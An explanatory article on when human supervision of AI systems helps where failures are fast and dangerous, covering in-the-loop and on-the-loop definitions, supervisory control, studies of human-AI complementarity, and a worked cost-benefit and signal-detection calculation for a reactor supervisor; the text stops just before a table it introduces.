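# Human-in-the-loop control of AI where failures are fast and dangerous: when supervision helps and why

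## What does it mean for a human to control an AI system while it runs?

Human supervision of an AI system means that a person monitors the system while it runs and can correct, stop or replace it. Hospitals, vehicle operators, industrial plants and armed forces use some form of it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The idea is older than modern AI, and engineers and psychologists developed much of its vocabulary over decades of work on aircraft, nuclear power stations and factories. The supervisor's job is to prevent harm when the system makes an error that nothing else would stop. How well a person can do this depends heavily on how quickly the error causes harm.

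German road traffic law permits driverless vehicles in regular traffic and gives each one a supervisor of this kind, called a "technical supervisor". The Library of Congress (2021) describes this supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and activate driving manoeuvres for it. According to the German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, only the vehicle's own functions steer it, so the supervisor does not drive it by remote control. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time either, because the vehicle must alert them when somebody has to release a manoeuvre or switch the autonomous driving off, as the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains.

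Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry on a street with a solid centre line and can only pass by breaking a traffic rule. Under the draft law, as summarised by the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *New German draft law on autonomous driving*, the vehicle must then enter a "minimum risk state" by itself. This is a safe fallback state, a condition of low danger such as standing still off the road. The supervisor has to notice the alert, understand that the lorry is not going to move and that the oncoming lane is clear, decide whether to let the shuttle cross the line and, if so, act by approving the manoeuvre. The vehicle's software then checks the instruction and does not carry it out if doing so would endanger other road users.

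To intervene successfully in a running AI system, a person must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, calls these steps monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and illustrates them with a radiologist. The radiologist spots a false finding in the output of a scan-reading tool, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to overrule it and changes the report. The paper presents the steps as a feedback loop because each intervention changes the situation and gives the supervisor something new to monitor.

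The response time is the time a person needs for the four steps. The available time runs from the first detectable sign of a failure to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. For the shuttle behind the lorry, the available time is practically unlimited because the shuttle is already standing still. But suppose the same shuttle is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and its software fails to register a pedestrian. The shuttle covers almost 14 metres every second, and the software sends no alert because it has detected nothing wrong. A supervisor in a control room probably could not prevent the harm, even with the same legal powers as before.

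### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A human is in the loop if the system cannot complete an action without that person's decision. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can override it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can stop or change the individual action.

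Writers use "in the loop" and "out of the loop" inconsistently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies "human in the loop" to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for people who review and approve actions before the system executes them. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, use "out of the loop" in a second sense, for an operator who is on duty and has full authority but has lost situation awareness, a correct grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Such an operator is slow to identify a problem or cannot respond to it properly.

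Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what the person causes instead of by a spatial metaphor. They define a human as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, when nobody outside it intervenes, but that human could intervene to prevent, modify or override the result. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even if it has become routine.

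In practice, the easiest way to tell a gate from a switch is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The action waits at a gate but goes ahead with a switch. This matters a great deal for fast failures, because a supervisor may respond too late. A late approval only delays the action, while a late override lets the error through. A gate therefore seems better for dangerous actions, but only where waiting is itself safe. For example, a car that needed a person's permission to brake would hit the obstacle while it waited.

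One person can also hold several of these positions at once, for different decisions. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, but cannot intervene in the braking once it starts. The German technical supervisor is similarly a gate for the manoeuvre around the lorry and a switch for ordinary driving. Calling a whole vehicle or hospital system "human in the loop" is therefore not very informative. Manheim and Homewood (2025) show in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the boundary of the system is also partly a choice. A manager can describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector as a machine plus an outside check, or as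 a single system with a human in the loop.

Baum and Laux further divide on-the-loop supervision by when the correction takes effect:

- In synchronous supervision, a person can intervene before the individual output takes effect. Somebody who watches a dashboard with a stop button is the standard case, but a reviewer who checks a batch of decisions before their release also qualifies, even if the review takes a day.
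- In asynchronous supervision, the person reviews what the system has already done and changes how it will behave later. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. The tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week.
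- In anticipatory supervision, the person sets limits in advance and revises them in the light of experience, for example by adjusting how sensitive a car's emergency braking is.

A dangerous failure is an AI error that will cause severe harm unless something or someone stops it. Only synchronous supervision can stop one that is already under way. The tutors could improve the assistant's later answers, but the student had already read the bad one. That is tolerable in a statistics exercise, but it may not be when the answer is a drug dose.

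As people use more AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions on a user's behalf, much of the supervision is shifting from approving actions in advance towards stopping the system when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. It proposes combining approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Developers would relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

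Moving away from approvals need not weaken supervision. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, oversees nothing, whereas a well-prepared person on the loop may provide better protection. Manheim and Homewood likewise insist that having a human in the loop does not show that anyone meaningfully supervises the system. Both points seem right, so the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" indicate who can affect an action, but not whether that person will do so in time.

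### Supervisory control

The most influential account of the supervisor's whole job comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who called it supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits and steps in from time to time, while a computer runs the continuous control. Tsamados and colleagues quote Sheridan's strict definition, which has two loops. In the inner loop, sensors continuously take measurements, the computer compares them with its current goal, and motors or valves make the corrections. In the outer loop, the person gives occasional commands and receives occasional reports. The shuttle's software keeps the vehicle in its lane through the inner loop, and the supervisor releases a manoeuvre through the outer loop.

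Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, which follow one another in time:

1. Plan, before operation, what task to do and how to do it.
2. Teach the computer the plan, usually by programming it.
3. Monitor the automatic action, to make sure that all goes to plan and to detect failures.
4. Intervene, either to take over once the system has reached its goal or to interrupt it in an emergency and give it a new goal.
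5. Learn from experience, so as to do better next time.

The four steps of an intervention all fall within monitoring and intervening, the only roles a person has to perform under time pressure. Planning, teaching and learning can take weeks, and they correspond roughly to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory and asynchronous supervision. Even when a failure is too fast for anyone to interrupt, a human can still have shaped the outcome by deciding earlier where the shuttle may drive and how fast.

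Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a human does the whole job before handing it to the computer to implement, and at the highest, the computer does everything and decides whether to tell the human about it. The scale became very popular, but Tsamados and colleagues object that there is no proper guidance on how to apply it in different contexts, and note that Sheridan never meant it as a guideline. Baum and Laux add that the scale treats the change from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, even though the computer needs the human's approval to act at level 5 and acts unless the human stops it at level 6.

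### Three properties that people tend to run together

"High-stakes", "fast" and "real-time" are better treated as three separate properties because they affect a supervisor in different ways, although discussions of human control often use them as near-synonyms.

A situation is dynamic if it keeps changing while the person thinks about it. It is time-sensitive if a correct decision loses most of its value if it comes late. It is safety-critical if an error can kill or injure people or cause other severe damage. The table gives a case for each property alone and one case that combines them. Baum and Laux discuss the judge, the warehouse and the intensive-care unit for other purposes, and the chat application comes from Bengio and colleagues.

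| Case | Dynamic | Time-sensitive | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that pick goods in a warehouse area without people | Yes | No: a late correction costs a few misplaced items | No |
| A chat application that answers everyday questions for millions of users | No: the question stays the same | Yes: users expect a reply at once | No, for most questions |
| A judge who decides on parole with the help of a computed risk score | No: the file stays much the same | No: the judge can take days | Yes: a released prisoner may injure someone |
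| A clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real cases don't separate this neatly. A warehouse becomes safety-critical when people are in it, and some questions to a chatbot concern an overdose. The distinctions are still useful because each property affects supervision differently. A successful intervention matters more when the decision is safety-critical. Success is less likely when the decision is time-sensitive, because the supervisor has little time to respond. In a dynamic situation, the supervisor's knowledge goes out of date, so someone who understood a patient's condition ten minutes ago may not understand it now.

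Gaube and colleagues apply their definition of oversight both to "dynamic and time-critical" decisions, such as those of autonomous vehicles, and to "high-stakes, deliberative" ones, such as medical and judicial decisions. But high-stakes decisions in intensive care, on the road and in air defence often leave no time to deliberate, which these pairings can obscure. An intervention is then more valuable because the stakes are high, but less likely to succeed because time is short.

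### What the supervisor is supposed to achieve

Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last.

Handover is the least demanding form of control. The AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and the human takes over. The shuttle behind the lorry is a mild example, because the supervisor takes over a single decision and leaves the driving to the vehicle. If the system detects that it has reached its limit and raises an alert, the person has much less to notice. They still need enough situation awareness to take control safely, which is hard for someone who was thinking about something else a moment before.

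Error detection demands more of the supervisor, who has to recognise that the system's behaviour is wrong while it keeps running without signalling a problem, and then decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this particular supervisor can detect it, and whether the available interventions work. The supervisor's judgment must also be somewhat independent of the system. In Baum and Laux's intensive-care example, long use of an early-warning system has changed the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system, but judges it partly by standards learned from it, and so may miss the same patients the system misses.

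The most demanding benefit, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is that the human and the AI together perform better than either would alone. To achieve this, the supervisor must intervene when the system is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Intervening when the system is working correctly is a false alarm, and it can do harm. For example, a needless emergency stop on a motorway may cause a collision. A supervisor who catches every error but also overrules many correct decisions may leave people worse off than the unsupervised system would have.

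The question "does human supervision help?" is therefore too vague, because a supervisor may be excellent at handover and poor at error detection. The answer also depends on whether the supervised system is compared with the human alone or the AI alone. A human and an AI together might outperform the human alone, which is useful to know when deciding whether to buy the system, but still do worse than the AI alone, in which case the supervisor is adding risk.

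### Where the experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues consider it important for humans to work with AI agents where wrong decisions can cause significant harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing, and they describe human oversight and overrides as essential in some safety-critical applications. They make no policy recommendations, and they add that a human in the loop is "often impractical" because some decisions happen too quickly, human bias and error can compound the machine's mistakes, and people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it (automation bias). Their example of decisions that happen too quickly is a chat application with millions of users, where a single bad answer is rarely fatal, so it offers no guidance for decisions that are both dangerous and too fast for a person.

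Michael Santoro, a professor of management who wrote on military AI for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that late human overrides are least reliable where the stakes and time pressure are highest. Santoro also argues that the familiar rule (the higher the stakes, the more a human belongs in the loop) is wrong in important respects. Under Santoro's approach, people would still set the balance between different kinds of error when they design the system. During operation, they would watch for signs that the system is failing as a whole, without second-guessing its individual decisions.

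The two positions overlap, since Bengio and colleagues accept that speed restricts what people can do, and Santoro keeps a human monitor. They disagree about the person who is meant to stop a particular dangerous action at the last moment. Bengio and colleagues consider this person an imperfect safeguard that some applications need, while Santoro thinks it is a mistake to rely on such a person as the primary safeguard. Santoro's article offers an argument but no measurements, and the argument depends partly on the assumption that the operator, who works under extreme time pressure, knows no more than the system does. That is true of someone who looks at the same sensor data on a screen, but much less obviously true of a nurse at the bedside or a driver who can see a police officer waving traffic back.

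## What can a human supervisor add that the AI lacks?

A supervisor who receives the same data as the system, makes the same mistakes and pursues the same goal can improve on it only by luck. To prevent harm, the supervisor has to add something the system lacks. Information that the system does not receive can help the supervisor catch it failing at its task. So can a tendency to make different errors, because the supervisor will then get some cases right that the system gets wrong. The supervisor may also have the authority to change the goal, or be someone who can be held accountable for the outcome, and these matter even when the system does its task perfectly.

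Tsamados and colleagues draw much the same distinction between performance control and socio-legal control. In performance control, a person corrects or replaces a system that malfunctions or becomes unreliable in unexpected circumstances. In socio-legal control, a person recognises that the situation calls for a legal or moral decision that the system cannot make. The two can conflict, as when an operator deliberately worsens performance by halting a smoothly running system to check whether its task is still lawful. They think existing approaches tend to favour performance, possibly because socio-legal interventions are so hard to define in practice.

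### Information from outside the system

An AI system acts on the inputs its designers gave it, and a person nearby often has information that the system lacks. Suppose an electrode comes loose and a heart monitor shows a flat line while the patient is sitting up and talking. A nurse who can see the patient can dismiss the alarm without being better than the monitor at interpreting heart signals.

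The best-known case of this kind involved no AI in the modern sense. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the warning system was new, and ground-based radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had in fact registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

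Petrov was right because he knew things that the computers did not take into account. But one success cannot show how often such a supervisor would be right. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but would have failed in a real attack. Petrov's main argument would have misled him if a war had begun with a small strike. Measuring how reliable officers were would require a record of how they judged both real and false alarms, and there were no real ones. It is also unclear what would have happened if Petrov had judged the alarm real, because the decision to retaliate lay with people above him. He also had minutes to think, which the supervisor of a moving vehicle does not have.

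Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review can work for narrow AI (systems built for a single task) because the reviewer has information from outside the system. When such a tool gives a police officer a score with a known error rate, the officer judges whether the score makes sense given everything else about the case, without rechecking the calculation. They argue that this kind of review fails when a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis. To find an error in a summary of witness statements, a reviewer has to know what the statements contain, and reading them all means doing the work again.

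That argument seems too strong as a general rule, because a reviewer can check a sample, and an officer who was at the scene may spot a false claim at once. The argument is much more convincing when time is short, because nobody can redo the analysis and the supervisor can rely only on what they already know.

### Errors that differ from the system's

A supervisor with no extra information can still help if they fail on different cases from the AI. Suppose an AI system errs in 2% of cases, or 200 in 10,000. If those cases are no harder for the supervisor than any others, and the supervisor misses 10% of the errors, 20 get through, or 0.2% of all cases. If instead the same cues mislead both, and the supervisor misses 60% of the errors, 120 get through, or 1.2% of all cases. Harm is then six times as frequent, even though the system is no worse and the supervisor may be just as good on ordinary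 cases.

A human supervisor and an AI can make errors on the same cases for several reasons. Fog makes a pedestrian hard for both a camera and a driver to see. People and machines may also rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out for scientific work. A person who sees the system's answer before forming their own may also adopt it.

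*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the errors of people and current models overlap. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, which included factual questions, conversations in which a model might be lying, and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. At least three people judged each item. When they had no help, their most common answer was right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for the Claude Sonnet model.

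If these errors had been independent, people would also have been right on about 62.5% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. They were right on only 36.7%, so they missed almost two-thirds of the model's errors, which is close to the pessimistic case in the example above. People were still more useful than a second model would have been. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

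People were worse at catching the AI's errors when it helped them. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong when it answered alone. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, although they became better at recognising safe plans. This was not a controlled trial, so it does not prove that the help caused the change. But it suggests that judging a supervisor's tools by average accuracy can mislead, because the average hardly changed while people caught fewer of the errors they were there to catch.

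Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models score below 70%, so their figures do not measure how many errors people would catch in work that AI does well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a different mix of tasks and found less for people to contribute. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the items, and the majority answer from human raters was right on 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. Choosing between the two answers according to their confidence gained just 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

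Knowing when to trust the person is therefore a problem in itself. Shi and colleagues calculated that always picking the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The best selection methods they could build did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports a more encouraging result. People and an AI checked facts in AI-written text, and combining their ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. An AI assistant improved the human ratings further, but people relied too much on its verdicts, explanations and confidence levels. They judged more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

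None of the people in these experiments had to stop anything in motion. The experiments show roughly what human judgment can contribute to answering a question, and it can probably contribute less when a person has only two seconds to act.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The average loss was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) in Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that researchers can compare tasks with different scoring. A difference of 0.23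 is conventionally a small effect.

The same combinations gained 0.64 over people alone. AI usually helped the people, but the people usually made the result worse than the better of the two would have achieved alone.

The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Two tasks in a study by Cabrera and colleagues, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show both patterns. People were 81% accurate at classifying images of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%.

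In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Some arithmetic supports this. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If their errors are independent and a doctor overrules the tool at every disagreement, then in 100 cases the doctor corrects 8 of the tool's 10 errors. But the doctor also wrongly overrules 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

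If the accuracies are reversed, the doctor corrects 18 of the tool's 20 errors and spoils only 8 of its 80 correct answers. A doctor who is more accurate than the tool can therefore improve the results even by overruling it often, and does better still by deferring when unsure. A less accurate doctor has to identify the few disagreements in which they are right, and has less skill for doing so.

These results should be applied to supervisors with care. The pooled figure combines very different experiments, whose results varied enormously. The experiments mostly measured overall accuracy or quality, which counts trivial and fatal errors equally, whereas a supervisor of a dangerous system can ignore the trivial ones. Most participants also took advice on one case after another rather than watching a running system for a rare failure. The meta-analysis undermines the assumption that adding a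 person must make any system safer, but it does not prove that supervisors make dangerous systems worse.

The same pattern appears with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to carry out a second meta-analysis, restricted to generative AI and based almost entirely on different experiments. As of October 2026 it covered 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, combinations did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two was better alone. This loss is larger than in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the difference may be due to chance.

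Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This association had not been statistically significant in 2024, when only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Another possible explanation for the losses is that participants never had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants were told whether the answers were correct. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination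 tended to beat the better of the human or AI alone by about 0.3, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small loss. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by about 0.3. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so feedback may not have caused the difference.

If it is causal, it is promising for work where the right answer soon becomes known, such as reading scans that a biopsy later confirms. It is less helpful for dangerous failures because they are rare, and a supervisor who sees one in five years learns very little from ordinary operation about when to overrule the system.

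### Changing the goal and answering for the outcome

Suppose a passenger has a heart attack on a flight from Madrid to Oslo. The autopilot is holding its course correctly, but the captain decides to land in Bordeaux. The captain would still have to make this decision with a more accurate autopilot, because greater accuracy only improves how well the autopilot follows the course it was given.

A human supervisor can add the authority to decide, even when the AI can propose the right decision. Suppose a passenger on a flight may die unless the plane diverts, which would disrupt the plans of the other 180. Designers could program priorities for such cases in advance, or a capable AI could recognise the emergency and propose the diversion itself. Somebody must still have the right to decide that one passenger's life outweighs the others' plans, and most people would currently give that right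 to the captain, even if the AI's proposal is excellent.

Tsamados and colleagues add that such decisions require someone who is morally accountable, which the system cannot be. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why organisations assign this responsibility to people. Guidelines contain imprecise terms (a treatment should be "proportional" to its risks, for example), and people are thought to be better at judging what such terms mean in a particular situation. People are also legal persons, unlike machines, so a court can hold them to account.

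A human supervisor can also be held accountable. Having to explain a collision in court does not make a supervisor brake sooner, but it may make them prepare more carefully, and it gives victims someone to question. However, a supervisor can be blamed without ever having had a real chance to intervene. In-Mind describes a related risk for patients. People are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, partly because they assume that the human can explain or correct the result. If the doctor can do neither, patients trust the diagnosis more even though it is no more accurate.

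Van den Bosch and colleagues tested how the division of work affects this kind of decision. In February 2021, 21 people without medical training played a physician in a pandemic. They had to sort 16 fictitious patients, with three intensive-care beds and six ordinary hospital beds, and send the rest home. Each participant first worked alone and then tried three arrangements in random order:

- **Advice:** a software agent provided information and a recommendation, and the person decided.
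- **Division:** the person assigned some of the patients to the agent and decided about the others.
- **Delegation:** the person instructed the agent in advance, and the agent decided about everyone.

A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines for triage. Compliance was highest under division, followed by advice. Compliance under delegation did not differ significantly from compliance when the person worked alone. More simulated patients also survived under advice and division than under delegation.

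One reason may be that many participants deliberately bent the guidelines, and the agents could not follow these changes of priority. For example, a severely ill but otherwise fit patient was entitled to intensive care, but participants might choose an ordinary ward because the patient might survive there and a bed would stay free for somebody in a worse state. By relaxing the rules for individuals, they came closer to the guidelines' aim of doing good for as many people as possible.

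This was a small experiment with lay people and a simple scoring agent, and a current model might handle delegation much better. Since everyone worked alone first, practice may also explain part of the improvement over that round. The comparison between the three arrangements is more reliable because their order was random. Its result fits the finding that human-AI combinations do better when each party has its own part of the task.

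Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though the agent made every decision under delegation. With only 21 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but a supervisor's feeling of control is not reliable evidence that they have it. Delegation did reduce the moral strain that participants reported, which is worrying if the supervisor is there so that somebody feels responsible.

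### Should the AI first have to be better than people?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because human judgment is not good enough, a human has no sound basis for choosing which of those decisions to accept. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have increasingly moved, somewhat reluctantly, towards a strict rule that people should not use AI for safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly better at them than a proficient human.

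Human supervisors stay alert while a machine fails often but check it less once it works most of the time, partly because of automation bias, and training does little to prevent this. A system that is fairly reliable but no better than an expert is therefore particularly dangerous, because its supervisor no longer expects the errors it still makes. If the system makes far fewer errors than an expert would, the supervisor's inattention matters much less.

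Where no system is good enough for the whole task, supporters of the rule recommend splitting it. Software does only the parts it does better than people, and a person does the rest without having to watch the software. In 2018, for example, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned software that could approve simple injury claims but not refuse them, and that passed complicated claims to staff. A software error would then cost money but would not deprive an injured person of support. Supporters also cautiously allow an exception for tools so visibly imperfect that their users keep thinking for themselves.

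The rule fits the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better and a person had the final say. But they also found that combinations gained most when the AI was worse than people, and the rule would forbid most of those combinations. A bird expert who refused the inferior classifier would have stayed at 81% accuracy instead of reaching 90%. Supporters of the rule could reply that judging one picture at a time is very different from watching a reliable machine for hours. This reply seems right for a person on the loop. It is weaker for a person in the loop who makes every decision anyway and uses the AI as a second opinion, at least while there is time to consider it.

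An AI that does better than people on average in a test can still do worse in particular cases. A driving system could have a quarter as many accidents as a good driver and still steer into floodwater that any driver would avoid. Conditions can also change after the test, for instance when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients or somebody knocks a camera out of position.

If a system is much better than people, a supervisor who second-guesses its ordinary decisions will probably do more harm than good. The supervisor should intervene when they have a specific concern that the system's accuracy does not address, such as a blocked sensor, a situation unlike those in which the system proved itself, or a goal that no longer applies. To do this well, the supervisor must know where and how the system was tested. How much better than people the system must be to justify this restraint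 depends on how many errors the supervisor would catch, how often they would intervene needlessly, and how much harm each mistake would do.

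## How can you calculate whether a supervisor is worth having?

A short calculation combines these quantities into the supervisor's net benefit, in dollars per hour of operation, compared with running the same system without supervision. For example, suppose an AI system controls a chemical reactor. Its dangerous failure is to let the reactor overheat, and an engineer in the control room can shut the reactor down. All figures for this plant are hypothetical.

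### Building the sum term by term

Suppose the AI lets the reactor overheat once every 10,000 hours on average, so the rate of dangerous failures, p, is 0.0001 per hour. Each failure causes 10 million dollars of damage unless somebody intervenes successfully, so the loss avoided by a successful intervention, L, is 10 million dollars. Without a supervisor, the expected loss is p × L, or 1,000 dollars an hour.

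The engineer can prevent only part of this loss. The chance that they notice a failure, d, is 0.9. If they notice it, the chance that they act before the damage becomes unavoidable, t, is 0.8. If they act in time, the chance that the action is right, r, is 0.9, because somebody in a hurry may open the wrong valve. The product d × t × r is 0.648, so the engineer prevents slightly less than two-thirds of the failures and saves $648 an hour, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

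Supervision also has costs. The engineer shuts down a healthy reactor once in 1,000 hours, so the rate of wrong interventions, w, is 0.001 per hour. Each one costs 50,000 dollars in lost production (K), which comes to 50 dollars an hour. The engineer's pay, training and equipment (c) cost another 100 dollars an hour. The full sum is:

Net benefit per hour = p × d × t × r × L − w × K − c

For the reactor, this is 648 − 50 − 100, or +498 dollars an hour. This calculation assumes that a wrong action during a real failure leaves the damage unchanged. If opening the wrong valve could make an explosion worse, the extra damage would also have to be subtracted.

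Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for L gives the break-even loss, the smallest loss per failure at which the supervisor is worth the cost:

Break-even loss = (w × K + c) / (p × d × t × r)

The table shows how the results change if the reactor overheats so fast that the engineer is rarely in time, or if the AI becomes ten times safer.

| Case | Loss prevented per hour | Costs per hour | Net benefit per hour | Break-even loss |
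|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 648 dollars | 150 dollars | +498 dollars | 2.3 million dollars |
| Chance of acting in time (t) falls to 0.05 | 41 dollars | 150 dollars | −110 dollars | 37 million dollars |
| Failure rate (p) falls to 0.00001 | 65 dollars | 150 dollars | −85 dollars | 23 million dollars |

The engineer is not worth the cost in either case, but for different reasons. With the safer AI, there is little left to prevent. The expected loss without a supervisor is only 100 dollars an hour, much less than the 502 dollars an hour that the remaining failures, needless shutdowns and supervision cost in the original plant with its engineer. In the fast case, the expected loss without a supervisor is still 1,000 dollars an hour, but the engineer can do almost nothing about it, so the plant needs some other protection.

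The benefit grows in proportion to the possible damage, but it stays at zero if the engineer is never in time. If they are in time in 5% of cases and the possible damage rises to 100 million dollars, the net benefit becomes positive again, at about 255 dollars an hour. But the engineer prevents only 4% of an expected loss of 10,000 dollars an hour, so the plant is almost as dangerous as without them. A positive net benefit shows that the supervisor is better than nothing, but not that the supervised system is safe enough to run.

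Because the factors multiply, improving the weakest one often helps most. In the fast case, raising the chance of acting in time from 5% to 10% would double the loss prevented, while noticing every failure instead of 90% of them would increase it by only 11%.

### How sure should a supervisor be before stepping in?

The engineer can catch more failures by shutting the reactor down at the slightest irregularity, but this also causes more needless shutdowns, so the chance of noticing a failure and the rate of wrong interventions are linked. Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments based on uncertain evidence, measures separately how well a person can tell failures from normal operation and how readily they act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

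Suppose the engineer could combine all the signs, such as temperature and pressure, into one score for how alarming the reactor looks. The score varies by chance even when nothing is wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for normal operation and a higher one for failures. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′, which is different from the d in the sum above:

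d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity index d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well a supervisor can tell failures from normal operation. H is the share of failures in which the person steps in, F is the share of normal cases in which they step in, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A person with a d′ of zero cannot tell failures from normal operation, while a person with a d′ of 2 can correctly judge about 84% of failures and about 84% of normal cases.

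The threshold is the score above which the person steps in. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, includes the standard formula for the best threshold. A person should step in if the evidence is at least β* times as likely during a failure as during normal operation:

β* = (chance of normal operation / chance of failure) × (value of rightly holding back + cost of a false alarm) / (value of catching a failure + cost of a miss)

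For the reactor, a false alarm costs K. Stepping in during a real failure is worth t × r × L on average, because an action that is late or wrong saves nothing. The formula becomes:

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × K / (t × r × L)

If the engineer makes one judgment an hour, β* is about 69. The threshold is this high because normal hours outnumber failures by 9,999 to 1. When the evidence just reaches it, the chance that the reactor is really failing is only about 0.7%. Shutting the reactor down is still worthwhile because the benefit of catching a failure is 144 times the harm of a false alarm.

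The best threshold, β*, rises to about 690 if the AI becomes ten times safer, because the same warning signs are then more likely to be harmless. If the possible damage doubles, β* falls to about 35. Cheaper interventions also let a supervisor act on weaker suspicions. If a needless shutdown costs only 500 dollars, β* falls to 0.7, and the engineer should act even when the evidence slightly favours normal operation.

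Time pressure raises the threshold, β*, so the engineer needs stronger evidence but has less time to gather it. If the engineer's chance of acting in time falls to 5%, β* rises to about 1,100, because the intervention will probably fail while a needless shutdown does as much harm as before.

The original example assumes a very capable engineer, because noticing 90% of failures with one needless shutdown in 1,000 hours requires a sensitivity of about 4.4. The next table shows what engineers with different sensitivities would achieve with the best threshold if everything else stayed the same.

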